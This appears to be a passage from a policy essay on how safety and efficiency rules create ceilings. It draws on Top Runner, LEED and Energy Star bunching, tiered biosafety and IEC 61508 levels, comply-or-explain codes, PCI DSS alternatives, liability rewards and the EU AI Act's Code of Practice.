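All of these methods need to identify the leader correctly. ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation centre, reported that refrigerators had improved by 55.2% between 1998 and 2004, against a forecast of 30.5%. Manufacturers had measured this with a laboratory test that didn't resemble a kitchen. Saito (2010), in *What role do industry sector initiatives play in Energy Efficient policy development*, gives the annual energy use of four models, in kWh:

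| Model | Old test | Actual use | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 725 | 724 |
| B | 380 | 581 | 522 |
| C | 180 | 522 | 463 |
| D | 270 | 793 | 733 |

Model D looked far more efficient than A and B on the old labels, but it used the most electricity of the four in practice. A regulator who chose the best performer from those labels could have rewarded skill at passing the test, as with European diesel cars. The test revised in 2006 gave results within about 11% of actual use for every model.

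Better tests would still need people to run them, and under Top Runner manufacturers report their own results. In 2008, four officials oversaw 21 products. The industry association buys some products and has outside laboratories check them, which helps a little, but the firms being checked are its members. Independent testing would also do little about the ratchet effect, because a laboratory can't test a technique that a firm has kept out of its products.

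### Setting targets by what is possible

A regulator can weaken the ratchet effect by basing the target on what is technically possible, so that a firm's own results matter less. The US appliance law does this, and Top Runner partly does so by adding expected progress to the performance of the best existing product. But the regulator has to get its information from someone, and the California board relied on the oil industry to tell it which fuels would be cost-effective. Top Runner's forecasts were also badly wrong, some too high and others too low. Puller suggests that publicly funded research may be justified where a single firm has reason to suppress innovation, and this research would give the regulator its own source of information.

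Gradual increases may also steer firms towards small improvements. The literature review *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* found some evidence that a "moving target" leads to incremental innovation, and stricter, more disruptive rules to more radical changes. A target based on the best existing product is especially likely to favour a better version of that product.

### Rewarding the leaders

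The most direct remedy is to reward the leading firm for showing what is achievable. In the two-year example, the firm gained 3 by improving at once and 6 by waiting, so a reward of more than 3, available only in the first year, would make improving at once the better choice. The reward could be money, preference in government purchasing or a label that customers care about. Japanese shops display up to five stars on some appliances, which gives manufacturers a reason to exceed the target.

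Delay can also work as a reward. If the regulator promised to leave the minimum at 5 for both years, the firm would collect the full 12. Top Runner's three to ten years of notice give a leader time to profit from its lead before competitors have to match it. The Clean Air Act instead excludes from the 12% average some plants that have only recently reached the strictest emission levels. Such a plant can improve without immediately tightening the floor for itself, but it also can't use the improvement to put immediate pressure on its rivals.

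The delay leaves the public worse off, since the laggards stay at 5 in the meantime. That may be acceptable in exchange for better refrigerators, but for a safeguard against a catastrophic accident it would usually make more sense to reward the leader with money and raise the minimum at once.

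## Dividing the requirement into tiers

If customers care about a label, a leading firm can gain by exceeding the minimum, and a label with several grades can give firms further back the same incentive. In the two-firm example, tiers at 6 and 8 would give the leader a reason to stay at its existing level.

In some schemes, such as those that award a gold label, firms choose their own tier. In others, the tier depends on how dangerous the work is. A laboratory that starts growing tuberculosis bacteria has to follow stricter rules than one that teaches students with baker's yeast. Nobody has to revise the rules when a laboratory takes on more dangerous work, because they already specify what each level of hazard requires. The criteria for a gold label, by contrast, stay the same until someone changes them, even if most firms can now meet them easily.

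### How building scores cluster above the award lines

The US Green Building Council runs LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a label for green buildings. In the versions covered by the best-known study of its tiers, a new building could earn up to 69 points. It needed 26 to be certified, 33 for silver, 39 for gold and 52 for platinum. The 39th point makes about as much difference to a building's performance as the 38th, but only the 39th moves it from silver to gold.

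In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) measured how strongly the award lines influence builders. They counted how many of 5,238 projects earned each score. Then they set aside the two lowest and two highest scores in each tier, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and used it to predict how many projects would have earned each score if the lines had no effect. The excess mass at a score is the actual number of projects minus the predicted number.

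| Score | Actual buildings | Predicted buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 32, one point short of silver | 66 | 108 |
| 33, silver | 494 | 148 |
| 38, one point short of gold | 48 | 151 |
| 39, gold | 523 | 147 |
| 51, one point short of platinum | 1 | 14 |
| 52, platinum | 65 | 18 |

The excess is 346 buildings at the silver line and 376 at the gold line. With the platinum and basic certification lines included, the total is 942, or 18% of all projects, although the paper's text gives 798. A smaller excess appears one point above each line, probably because the council rejects some claimed points and careful builders claim extra ones as a precaution.

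I suspect that these figures are too high. The curve predicts 323 buildings at a score of 35 and 383 at 42, but only about 150 at 38 and 39. A curve meant to show the counts without any effect from the lines shouldn't dip there. The dip probably comes from the gap left by the scores that the researchers excluded. If the curve predicted about 350 buildings at 39, the excess there would be 173, less than half the published number. The clustering isn't in doubt, because the jump from 48 buildings to 523 doesn't depend on any curve. The researchers also tested an arbitrary score of 43, where no award changes, and found no significant jump.

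### Whether a label holds firms back or pulls them up

The owner of a building with 39 points might have planned for 37 and paid for two more to reach gold, or planned for 43 and dropped four that wouldn't have earned a higher tier. Matisoff and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that the tier thresholds made almost one building in five greener. But their figures also show about 910 fewer buildings than predicted at scores from 41 to 51, compared with about 210 fewer just below the gold threshold. Some of those 910 may have stopped early. The flaw in the curve also inflates these numbers, so we can't tell from them how many builders raised their scores and how many lowered them.

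Some separate evidence indicates that tiers may encourage builders to aim higher. Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan (2018), in *For what it's worth*, suggest that builders will wait longer for an energy-saving investment to pay off in exchange for the marketing benefits of a higher tier.

Refrigerators are more informative because their Energy Star requirement has become stricter over time. Energy Star is the EPA's voluntary label for products that use less energy. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum before 2004, 15% less from January 2004 and 20% less from April 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) tracked the models on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011 and found two clusters, one just meeting the legal requirement and one just meeting the Energy Star requirement. When the EPA announced a stricter requirement, usually a year ahead,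 manufacturers brought out models to meet it that same year. At one large retailer, 1,193 of the 2,752 models lost the label because of the 2008 change, and manufacturers soon discontinued models that had lost it.

The label therefore pulled the market upward, with fewer models at the legal minimum over time and more at the Energy Star line. But few models went beyond that line unless a new one was coming, so it was also a ceiling for most of the market.

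Labelled refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more, and a model that exceeded the threshold by a wide margin carried the same label as one that barely met it. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde warns that such a simple label may crowd out the best products. Manufacturers may also have held back improvements to avoid a stricter threshold later, which would be another example of the ratchet effect, but the clusters alone can't establish that.

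### Moving the line as the market catches up

If firms do only enough to qualify for a label, the organization that runs it can keep it demanding by raising the threshold. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA generally considers revising a specification once labelled products make up half of their market. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* describes a 2009 agreement under which specifications for long-lived products, such as home appliances, may be reviewed every three years or once labelled products reach a market share of about 35%.

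Market share is a good trigger for tightening a label's requirements because the label's success sets it off. It's also harder to manipulate than a target based on the best performer. A refrigerator maker that gives up the label to keep the total share of labeled models below 35% loses sales immediately, while its rivals get most of the benefit of delaying the stricter requirements.

But the trigger only prompts a discussion, and industry takes part in it. When the EPA revised its specification for windows, manufacturers argued that a proposed limit on heat loss in northern states would require large investments and make qualifying windows too expensive to be worth buying. NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the final version was weaker than some had hoped. A specification that is much harder to meet normally reduces the market share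 of qualifying windows, but the share barely fell when this one took effect. The EPA took its first steps towards this version in 2014, and it took effect in October 2023. A drafter could make delay harder by setting a default increase that applies a year after the share passes the trigger unless the agency publishes a different one.

### Keeping the name and changing the contents

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency, changed a standard that many organisations were legally required to meet. The standard, called the Essential Eight, consists of eight security measures, such as patching software and keeping backups, with maturity levels from 0 to 3. Since July 2022, the government has required its departments and many of its agencies to reach Level 2 on all eight.

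In November 2023 the Australian Signals Directorate rewrote the levels of its Essential Eight maturity model but kept their names, so "Level 2" in the government's policy became harder to meet. According to *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2023), Level 2 now requires organisations to use phishing-resistant login and to block a list of programs that was previously part of Level 3.

The ASD relaxed a few requirements at the same time. Organisations at Level 2 got a month instead of two weeks to patch the operating systems of ordinary workstations, and they no longer had to log certain Microsoft Office events, because specialists had found those logs of little use. A strict ban on weakening any single requirement could have blocked these changes, even though the level as a whole became more protective.

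The share of government bodies at Level 2 or above fell from 25% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, then recovered to 22% in 2025, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). For multi-factor login alone, the share fell from 54% to 23%, according to TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change*. The ASD attributes the fall to harder requirements, not worse security. A minister who saw only the headline figure could easily conclude that security had worsened, so an agency that revises its levels should report results under both the old and the new definitions for at least a year.

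An organisation's overall level was the level of its weakest measure. On each of seven measures, at least 46% of government bodies had reached Level 2 in 2025, but only 22% had reached it on all eight. An organisation could therefore improve a great deal without raising its overall level.

The successor framework, ASD Essentials, launched in October 2026 and rates each area of an organisation separately, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). This makes progress easier to see, but it may also reduce some of the pressure to improve the weakest area, where an attacker is most likely to get in.

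It is also unclear how the new framework will raise anyone's legal duty. An Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) official said that the agency could add new advice without "creating regulatory impacts", according to techpartner.news' *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*. This will make updates easier to publish, but organisations will not have to follow an update that has no regulatory impact. In *ASD Essentials*, the agency tells organisations to keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators announce changes.

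### How laboratories get a biosafety level

US guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describes four biosafety levels for work with microbes. Each adds precautions to the one before:

| Level | Typical microbe | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice, such as handwashing |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
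| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work, air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated area |

The level depends on both the microbe and the task. A laboratory considers how easily the microbe infects people, how ill they become, whether a treatment exists and whether the work could release it into the air. Staff can test blood samples containing HIV at level 2, for example, but growing the virus in industrial volumes calls for level 3. If a laboratory goes from one to the other, its duties increase even though nobody has changed the guidance. (AI developers' capability thresholds borrow this idea.)

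The laboratory usually makes the first assessment, and its institution's biosafety committee reviews many kinds of work. A higher biosafety level costs more and slows research, so the laboratory has a constant incentive to judge the hazard lower than it looks. Researchers may say that the strain is weakened, the quantities are small or the microbe is already dead.

The last argument did not hold at the CDC itself in June 2014. Staff in a level 3 laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the material to laboratories with weaker precautions. Bacteria later grew on the original plates. Dozens of employees were potentially exposed, but none fell ill. The rules for handling live anthrax were strict enough, but they stopped applying once staff decided, on too little evidence, that the bacteria were dead.

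### How a plant can argue its way to a lower level

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts off the supply to a tank when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in every 10 to 100 times the system is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows one in every 10,000 to 100,000.

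To find the level, the firm estimates how often an accident would happen without the system and compares this with the rate it can tolerate. Suppose pressure in the tank gets dangerously high once every ten years. A mechanical relief valve fails to release it 1 time in 50, and the tank then explodes. Without a shut-off system, there would be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 explosions a year. If someone is always nearby and the firm tolerates a fatal explosion only once every 100,000 years, the shut-off may fail at most 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005 of the time, or 1 in 200. This requires SIL 2.

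The firm can now add two assumptions that sound reasonable:

| Assumption | Fatal explosions a year without the shut-off | Failures allowed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is always nearby | 0.002 | 1 in 200 | SIL 2 |
| Someone is nearby only 10% of the time | 0.0002 | 1 in 20 | SIL 1 |
| An operator also responds to an alarm 9 times in 10 | 0.00002 | 1 in 2 | None |

The tank is as dangerous as before, but the firm no longer needs a system that meets any SIL. The assumptions may also contradict each other. If the operator responds to the alarm by walking over to look at the tank, someone is far more likely than usual to be nearby when it explodes. HSE's warning about estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten applies here too, since an error of that size changes the requirement by one SIL.

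At a higher safety integrity level (SIL), the firm must achieve a lower failure rate, may need duplicate sensors and valves, and must have the work assessed by someone more independent. A separate person in the same firm may be enough at SIL 1, whereas SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so it rarely has a credible failure rate. The standard instead recommends stricter development and testing techniques as the level rises. These recommendations can go out of date like any prescriptive rule. A triggered tier makes the duty rise with the hazard, but someone still has to revise each tier's requirements as technology improves.

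### Setting the number, spacing and top of the tiers

Drafters of a voluntary label have to decide how far apart to put its tiers. In the earlier cost model, a firm that would choose level *n* on its own loses (*t* − *n*)²/2 by moving up to a tier at *t*. If the label is worth 2 to the firm, it will move up at most two levels. With tiers four levels apart, firms in the upper half of each gap move up to the next tier, and the rest stay at the level they would have chosen without the label.

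Halving the gaps brings the next tier closer, but customers will probably value each step up the label less. If the value of a step also halves, to 1, firms will climb at most 1.4 levels, and about 71% of them will reach the next tier instead of 50%. But those firms climb less far, so the average rise across all firms stays at 0.5 (assuming that firms start evenly spread and none drops to a lower tier). Adding tiers therefore gains little unless customers take the extra ones into account. For triggered tiers, the better test is whether each level calls for clearly different precautions.

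The assessor's job also depends on the kind of tier. Firms seeking a label want to claim too high a tier. For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers sent the EPA a list of qualifying products, and the agency moved towards independent certification after government auditors found the programme too lenient. When a hazard triggers stricter requirements, firms want to claim too low a tier, so the assessor should examine the assumptions that lowered the hazard estimate before checking the safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice leaves AI developers to define their own risk tiers, so they can make choices that favour a low tier even before they estimate the hazard.

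The top tier needs its own rule because there is no higher tier to aim for. Of the 275 platinum buildings in the LEED study, 130 scored 52 or 53, and only one scored as high as 63. Publishing the exact score beside the award would give some owners a reason to score higher, and the council could add a tier once platinum became common.

To keep triggered tiers open at the top, a drafter has to decide what happens when a hazard exceeds the highest tier. Under IEC 61508, a firm can't claim that a single safety system is better than SIL 4, so a plant that needs more has to add other protection or redesign the process to be less dangerous. A drafter who can't yet describe adequate safeguards for the worst hazards can write a similar limit into the rule by barring work above the highest defined tier until the regulator has approved safeguards for it. Without that provision, a firm with an unprecedented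 hazard could meet the highest tier and claim to have done everything the standard required.

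## Allowing departures that are explained

Two firms in the same tier can still need different safeguards, and one may have found a better method than the rule requires. If the rule is binding, its drafter has to choose a requirement that suits both firms or foresee every exemption. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a firm may depart from the requirement if it publicly explains why.

### The Cadbury report

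In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee on company boards, chaired by Adrian Cadbury. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, two companies had suddenly collapsed although their published accounts looked healthy. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short code of best practice. Under the code, for example, a board should have at least three non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't help to run the company.

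No law required companies to follow the code, but the Stock Exchange planned to make every listed UK company state whether it complied and explain any departure. Auditors would review the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively. Shareholders would decide whether the explanations were good enough. Because they elect the directors, they could press a board to change or vote against it. The committee called this "market-based regulation".

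The committee expected a statute to work less well than a voluntary code because it would impose only a minimum, and boards might comply with its letter but not its spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies ignored the code, which gave them some reason to take it seriously.

The FRC now maintains its successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code. Companies must apply the Code's broad principles but may depart from its more specific provisions. The listing rules still require them to disclose departures and give reasons, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) explains.

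### Why the text can ask for more

Suppose an industry has ten firms. Eight can reach a safety level of 8 at a reasonable cost, but two have unusual equipment and can't exceed 6. A binding minimum has to be 6 unless the regulator is prepared to close those two firms. If every firm does only what the rule requires, the average is 6. With a comply-or-explain provision set at 8, eight firms reach 8, two explain why they are at 6, and the average is 7.6.

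If four of the eight capable firms give a flimsy excuse and stay at 6, the average is still 6.8. But a firm with a flimsy excuse could also drop to 3, so the drafter of a safety rule should keep 6 as a binding minimum.

Directors' contracts are an example. A director with a long notice period can collect a large payment after being dismissed for doing badly. The Cadbury code set a limit of three years unless shareholders approved more, and its 1998 successor, the Combined Code, called for one year or less. In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline still gave its executives two years' notice, explaining that one-year contracts would make it harder to compete for executives and protect its intellectual property. To allow this, a binding limit would have had to be two years or exempt companies like GlaxoSmithKline.

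Compliance rose considerably under the Combined Code, as these figures from Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, show:

| Provision | Companies complying, 1998–99 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' contracts of one year or less | 35% | 80% |
| A senior non-executive director to hear concerns | 57% | 92% |
| Average of the eight provisions studied | 76.7% | 91.4% |

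A regulator would have struggled to impose a binding rule that 65% of large companies were breaking on its first day. The corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002 also put pressure on boards, so the code may not account for all of the change. The FRC's chairman said more generally in a 2015 speech that the method had allowed "more demanding standards than can be done through hard rules" (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*).

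### What companies wrote

In *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that those departing from the code often gave standard explanations. According to the 2005 version of the study, they checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions each and found 1,576 departures in 10,288 checks.

The companies gave no reason for 17% of the departures, although the code required one. They gave a formulaic reason for roughly six in ten departures and a specific one for only about two in ten. In 1999, for example, Reuters said it had not named a senior non-executive director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". BBA had left the same post empty, but said that three non-executives had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one.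 A shareholder could check BBA's reason and ask about it again a year later.

The researchers counted a reason as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company. They didn't judge whether it made business sense, so probably fewer than two in ten reasons were good.

More recent reviews suggest that the problem persists. In 2023 the FRC still found unexplained departures and boilerplate, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) praises some companies for describing the risks of their alternative and what they did about them, but calls the quality of explanations inconsistent. The accounting firm Grant Thornton also rates explanations, but the figures in its *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb* could mean either that about three in ten companies that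 departed from the code explained themselves well or that nearly all did.

### Whether investors reacted

If shareholders judge the explanations, a company with a poor one should face some pressure to improve it. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found little sign of this. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance, which suggests that any pressure was to comply rather than to explain better.

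Share prices also suggest that few investors read the explanations. The researchers compared companies that complied or gave specific reasons with companies that gave formulaic reasons or none. After adjustment for company size and for share price relative to book value, the first group returned over 12% a year more. If many investors had been reading the explanations, they would have bought shares in the first group and sold shares in the second, which should have narrowed the gap. The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, because the gap is surprisingly large for a six-year sample and the adjustment left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

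The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. In its 2004 report, it said that its directors were "mindful" of the code and would "regularly review the situation". Shareholders apparently took no action while profits were good. In July 2004, after buying the rival chain Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Reviewing explanations only after something goes wrong would be of little use for a safety rule.

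### How the payment-card standard tests an alternative

Businesses that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS, from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). Version 4.0, published in 2022, introduced a "customized approach", under which a firm may replace the stated requirement with its own control if the control achieves the same objective. (The EU's Code of Practice lets AI developers use alternative security measures on a similar basis.)

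Suppose a requirement tells firms to lock any computer that has been idle for 15 minutes, with the objective that only the authorised user can use a session. A call centre wants to use badges that lock the computer ten seconds after an employee walks away. Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out what the firm and its assessor must do, which in this case would go roughly as follows:

1. The call centre describes the badge system in a document called a controls matrix and explains how it meets the objective.
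2. It writes a risk analysis to show that the badges protect at least as well as the 15-minute lock. If an employee leaves the desk 20 times a day for ten minutes, the old lock never triggers and the computer is exposed for 200 minutes. With badges, the exposure is about three minutes, plus another four if the employee forgets to take the badge 1 time in 50.
3. It tests the system, keeps the results and says how it will check that the badges go on working.
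4. An assessor reads all this, devises new tests for the badge system and carries them out. The standard's usual test, checking that the timer says 15 minutes, is no help here.

The assessor might ask what happens when someone goes home and leaves the badge on the desk. The computer would stay unlocked all night, whereas the old lock would have come on after 15 minutes. The call centre would have to fix this, perhaps by locking every computer at closing time, before the assessor could accept the badges.

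Assessors may not test a control that they helped to design. Senior management must approve the firm's evidence, and the firm must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months, according to the text of the standard on WithPCI. Some requirements allow no alternative. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* cites the ban on keeping sensitive authentication data, such as a card's security code, after a payment is authorised.

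The comparison with the stated requirement prevents a firm from arguing that a weaker control is good enough. If that were the only comparison, a firm could comply by matching the stated requirement even after attackers had learned to defeat it, so the comparison with the objective is also needed.

### What makes an explanation worth reading

| | UK governance code | PCI DSS customized approach |
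|---|---|---|
| What the firm must show | Its reasons for departing | That its control meets the objective and protects at least as well |
| Who judges | Any shareholder who takes an interest | An independent assessor |
| What happens if the case is weak | Often nothing | The firm has not met the requirement |

Someone whose job includes reading the explanations has to judge them. A fund that owns 1% of a company pays the whole cost of studying the company's reasons for a departure but gets only 1% of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the work to other shareholders. Laws that make AI developers publish their safety frameworks have the same weakness if no particular body has to read the frameworks.

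It matters what an explanation must contain, because a firm can always write something. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) recommends that companies give the background, a convincing reason for the alternative, the risks and how they are addressing them, and whether and when they intend to comply, all in plain language. One company justified keeping a chair who wasn't independent by saying that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Any company could say that, and it covers almost none of the recommended points. The FRC would expect the company to explain why a new chair might not have the same skills, how the board guards against a lack of challenge and what plans it has for a successor.

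A safety regulator should add a test result to that list, since a firm can describe a risk well without having reduced it. The regulator also needs a consequence for a weak case. The simplest is to treat the departure as a breach until the judge accepts the explanation, which gives the firm a reason to prepare a good one early. Urgent repairs should be an exception, so that a vendor patching a known flaw can install the patch at once and justify it within, say, 30 days.

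### When firms comply to avoid explaining

Critics object that firms comply mechanically because that is easier than explaining, which turns the provision into a ceiling. The FRC largely accepts this. FRC (2026) describes a culture in which investors and their advisers view departures with suspicion, and companies declare full compliance even where an alternative would serve them better. IoD's *From principles to prosperity*, a piece by a former supporter of comply or explain, says that large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and lack the resources to engage with them properly. It adds that a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions risks an angry reaction, "so why bother?" The author would remove the choice between complying and explaining, and have every company explain how it applied the principles.

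The numbers partly support the critics. The number of sampled companies disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and its predecessors. The FRC also found several companies that claimed full compliance instead of explaining a clear departure.

But part of the fall came from more companies following the code. Under one provision, companies should bring executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. Many companies used to explain departures from it, but only three departed from it in the 2025 review, and Grant Thornton found that alignment had become almost universal. The number of companies departing from any provision then rose to 39 out of 100 in 2026. That review was the first under a revised code and focused particularly on smaller companies, which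 depart slightly more often, so it's too early to say that attitudes have changed.

Mechanical compliance restores a ceiling, although usually a higher one than a binding rule would have set. If all ten firms in the earlier example complied to avoid explaining, the average would be 8, and two of them would be spending more than made sense. The more serious harm is that mechanical compliance can discourage a firm that has found a way to reach 10 by a method that doesn't match the text. The firm has to defend its method while its rivals at 8 explain nothing, so it may decide to stay at 8.

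The payment-card standard reduces this problem only a little. The call centre with the badges has to write a risk analysis every year, while a competitor only has to set a timer. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0* warns that the customized approach takes more effort at the start and is meant for organisations that already manage risk well. A drafter could reduce this work by publishing each alternative that an assessor accepts, with trade secrets removed, so other firms can adopt it without making the whole case again. When several firms have adopted the same alternative and it works better than the stated method, the drafter can write it into the next edition.

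Faure-Grimaud and colleagues offer a way to decide when a comply-or-explain provision can become binding. They compared how often companies that departed from a provision gave specific reasons with how often they gave none. By 2004, 98% of companies met the provision that non-executives make up at least a third of the board, and over the whole study period, companies that departed from it gave no explanation more often than a specific one. Making that provision binding would have done very little harm. Once a provision is binding, a drafter can add a stricter comply-or-explain provision at a level that only the better firms have reached.

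## Deciding what compliance earns in law

Whether a firm does more than a provision requires depends partly on what it gains in law by meeting it. In the two-firm example, a promise of no damages took the leader from 8 down to 6. Legislators can also offer less than that:

| Reward for complying | Effect in a lawsuit or investigation |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | The firm owes nothing, even if a reasonable firm would have done more |
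| Presumption | The firm wins unless the other side proves that it fell short |
| Evidence in the firm's favour | The judge or regulator gives compliance some weight |
| Smaller fine | The firm has still broken the law but pays less |
| Nothing | The firm only avoids the penalty for not complying |

Michigan came close to the top of this scale from 1996 to 2024 by protecting drug makers from most lawsuits over drugs that the federal regulator had approved. Most legal systems use rewards nearer the middle.

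### How small a reward creates a ceiling

Let *q* be the share of a firm's liability that compliance removes. If victims of a compliant firm recover only three-quarters of what they would otherwise have received, *q* is 0.25. The leader now minimizes *s*²/2 + (1 − *q*)(80 − 8*s*). Another unit of safety costs it *s* and saves it 8(1 − *q*), so it stops at 8(1 − *q*), or at the minimum of 6 if that is higher. With a compulsory minimum of 6, the results are:

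| Share of liability removed | Leader | Laggard | Expected harm | Harm that victims bear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6 | 38.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 48 |

The leader's safety falls to the minimum once compliance removes a quarter of its liability. Extending that reduction to full immunity doesn't make either firm less safe, but it shifts the rest of the cost of harm to the victims.

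A voluntary scheme does worse, because the discount must also be large enough for the laggard to join. The laggard pays 32 in total if it stays at 4. At 6 it would spend 18 on safety and expect damages of 16(1 − *q*), so it joins only if *q* is at least 0.125. At that discount the leader drops to 7, and expected harm is 40, the same as with no scheme. With a smaller discount, such as 0.1, the leader still qualifies and drops to 7.2 while the laggard stays at 4, which raises expected harm to 46.4.

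A fixed reward avoids this problem. If any firm that complies receives a benefit worth slightly more than 2, regardless of how much harm it causes, the laggard will move up to 6. The leader stays at 8, because each step of safety still saves it 8 in damages, and expected harm falls to 32. Preference for a public contract or fewer reporting duties could serve as this kind of reward.

### Why custom was no defence in *The T.J. Hooper*

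In the example, firms pay for whatever harm they cause. Under American negligence law, a firm usually pays only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care, so its liability depends heavily on whether compliance conclusively proves reasonable care.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner, like most other tug companies, had not supplied any.

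A federal appeals court held the tugs liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care. But a suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He concluded that courts must make the final decision on what care requires. On the German ladder, this standard is closer to the state of the art than to the generally accepted rules, and the court imposed it without any statute about radios.

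American courts treat safety statutes similarly. Under the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of case law, complying with a statute is evidence of care but doesn't rule out negligence if a reasonable firm would have taken further precautions. A railway that puts up the required warning sign at a crossing may still be liable for an accident there if the traffic obviously made a gate necessary. This is the third reward on the scale, and under it firms still have a reason to exceed the minimum.

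Federal law can override that rule, even where a statute appears to preserve it. A 1984 safety standard required car makers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in a small share of their 1987 models and in more cars each year after that. Alexis Geier sued after being injured in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. Under the statute behind the standard, compliance did not exempt anyone from liability at common law. The Supreme Court nevertheless blocked her claim in 2000, by five votes to four. It reasoned that a duty to fit airbags in every car would have conflicted with the regulator's deliberate choice to phase in a mix of devices.

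The schedule of increases had thus become a legal ceiling for each year it covered. In 2011 the court allowed a similar claim over lap belts, because giving manufacturers a choice had not been an important aim of that rule. A drafter who doesn't want a timetable to protect firms from such claims when they could safely move faster should therefore state in the rule that its steps are only minimums.

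### The EU's presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet the standard have a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

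The AI Act extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, but only as far as the standard covers their obligations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). If a standard dealt only with protecting a model from theft, a developer that met it would still have to show that it had properly assessed the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

A presumption can protect firms long after a standard has gone out of date, because an authority has to build a case against each firm that meets the standard. Under EU law, the Commission can withdraw or restrict a standard's reference in the Official Journal, but somebody first has to notice the problem and argue successfully for the change.

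No developer of general-purpose models can use this presumption yet. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was delaying standards for these models to test the Code of Practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard since. Amendments made to the AI Act in 2026, published on EUR-Lex, require it to make new requests "without undue delay", but only for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The system for producing standards may also change, because the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that governs it (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

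### What following the Code of Practice earns

The Code has a weaker legal effect. Under its objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A developer can therefore keep every commitment in the Code and still, in principle, breach the Act. A firm with a GDPR certificate is in a similar position.

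Signing still has advantages. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign have to show that they comply by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. If a signatory breaks the rules, the Commission must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine, according to the Commission's *Article 101*.

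The lighter paperwork is much like the fixed reward in the example, because it gives a developer a reason to sign without making accidents cheaper. The smaller fine is more of a discount on liability, and its effect depends on how generous the Commission is. A routine reduction of a quarter could matter as much to a developer as it did to the leader in the example.

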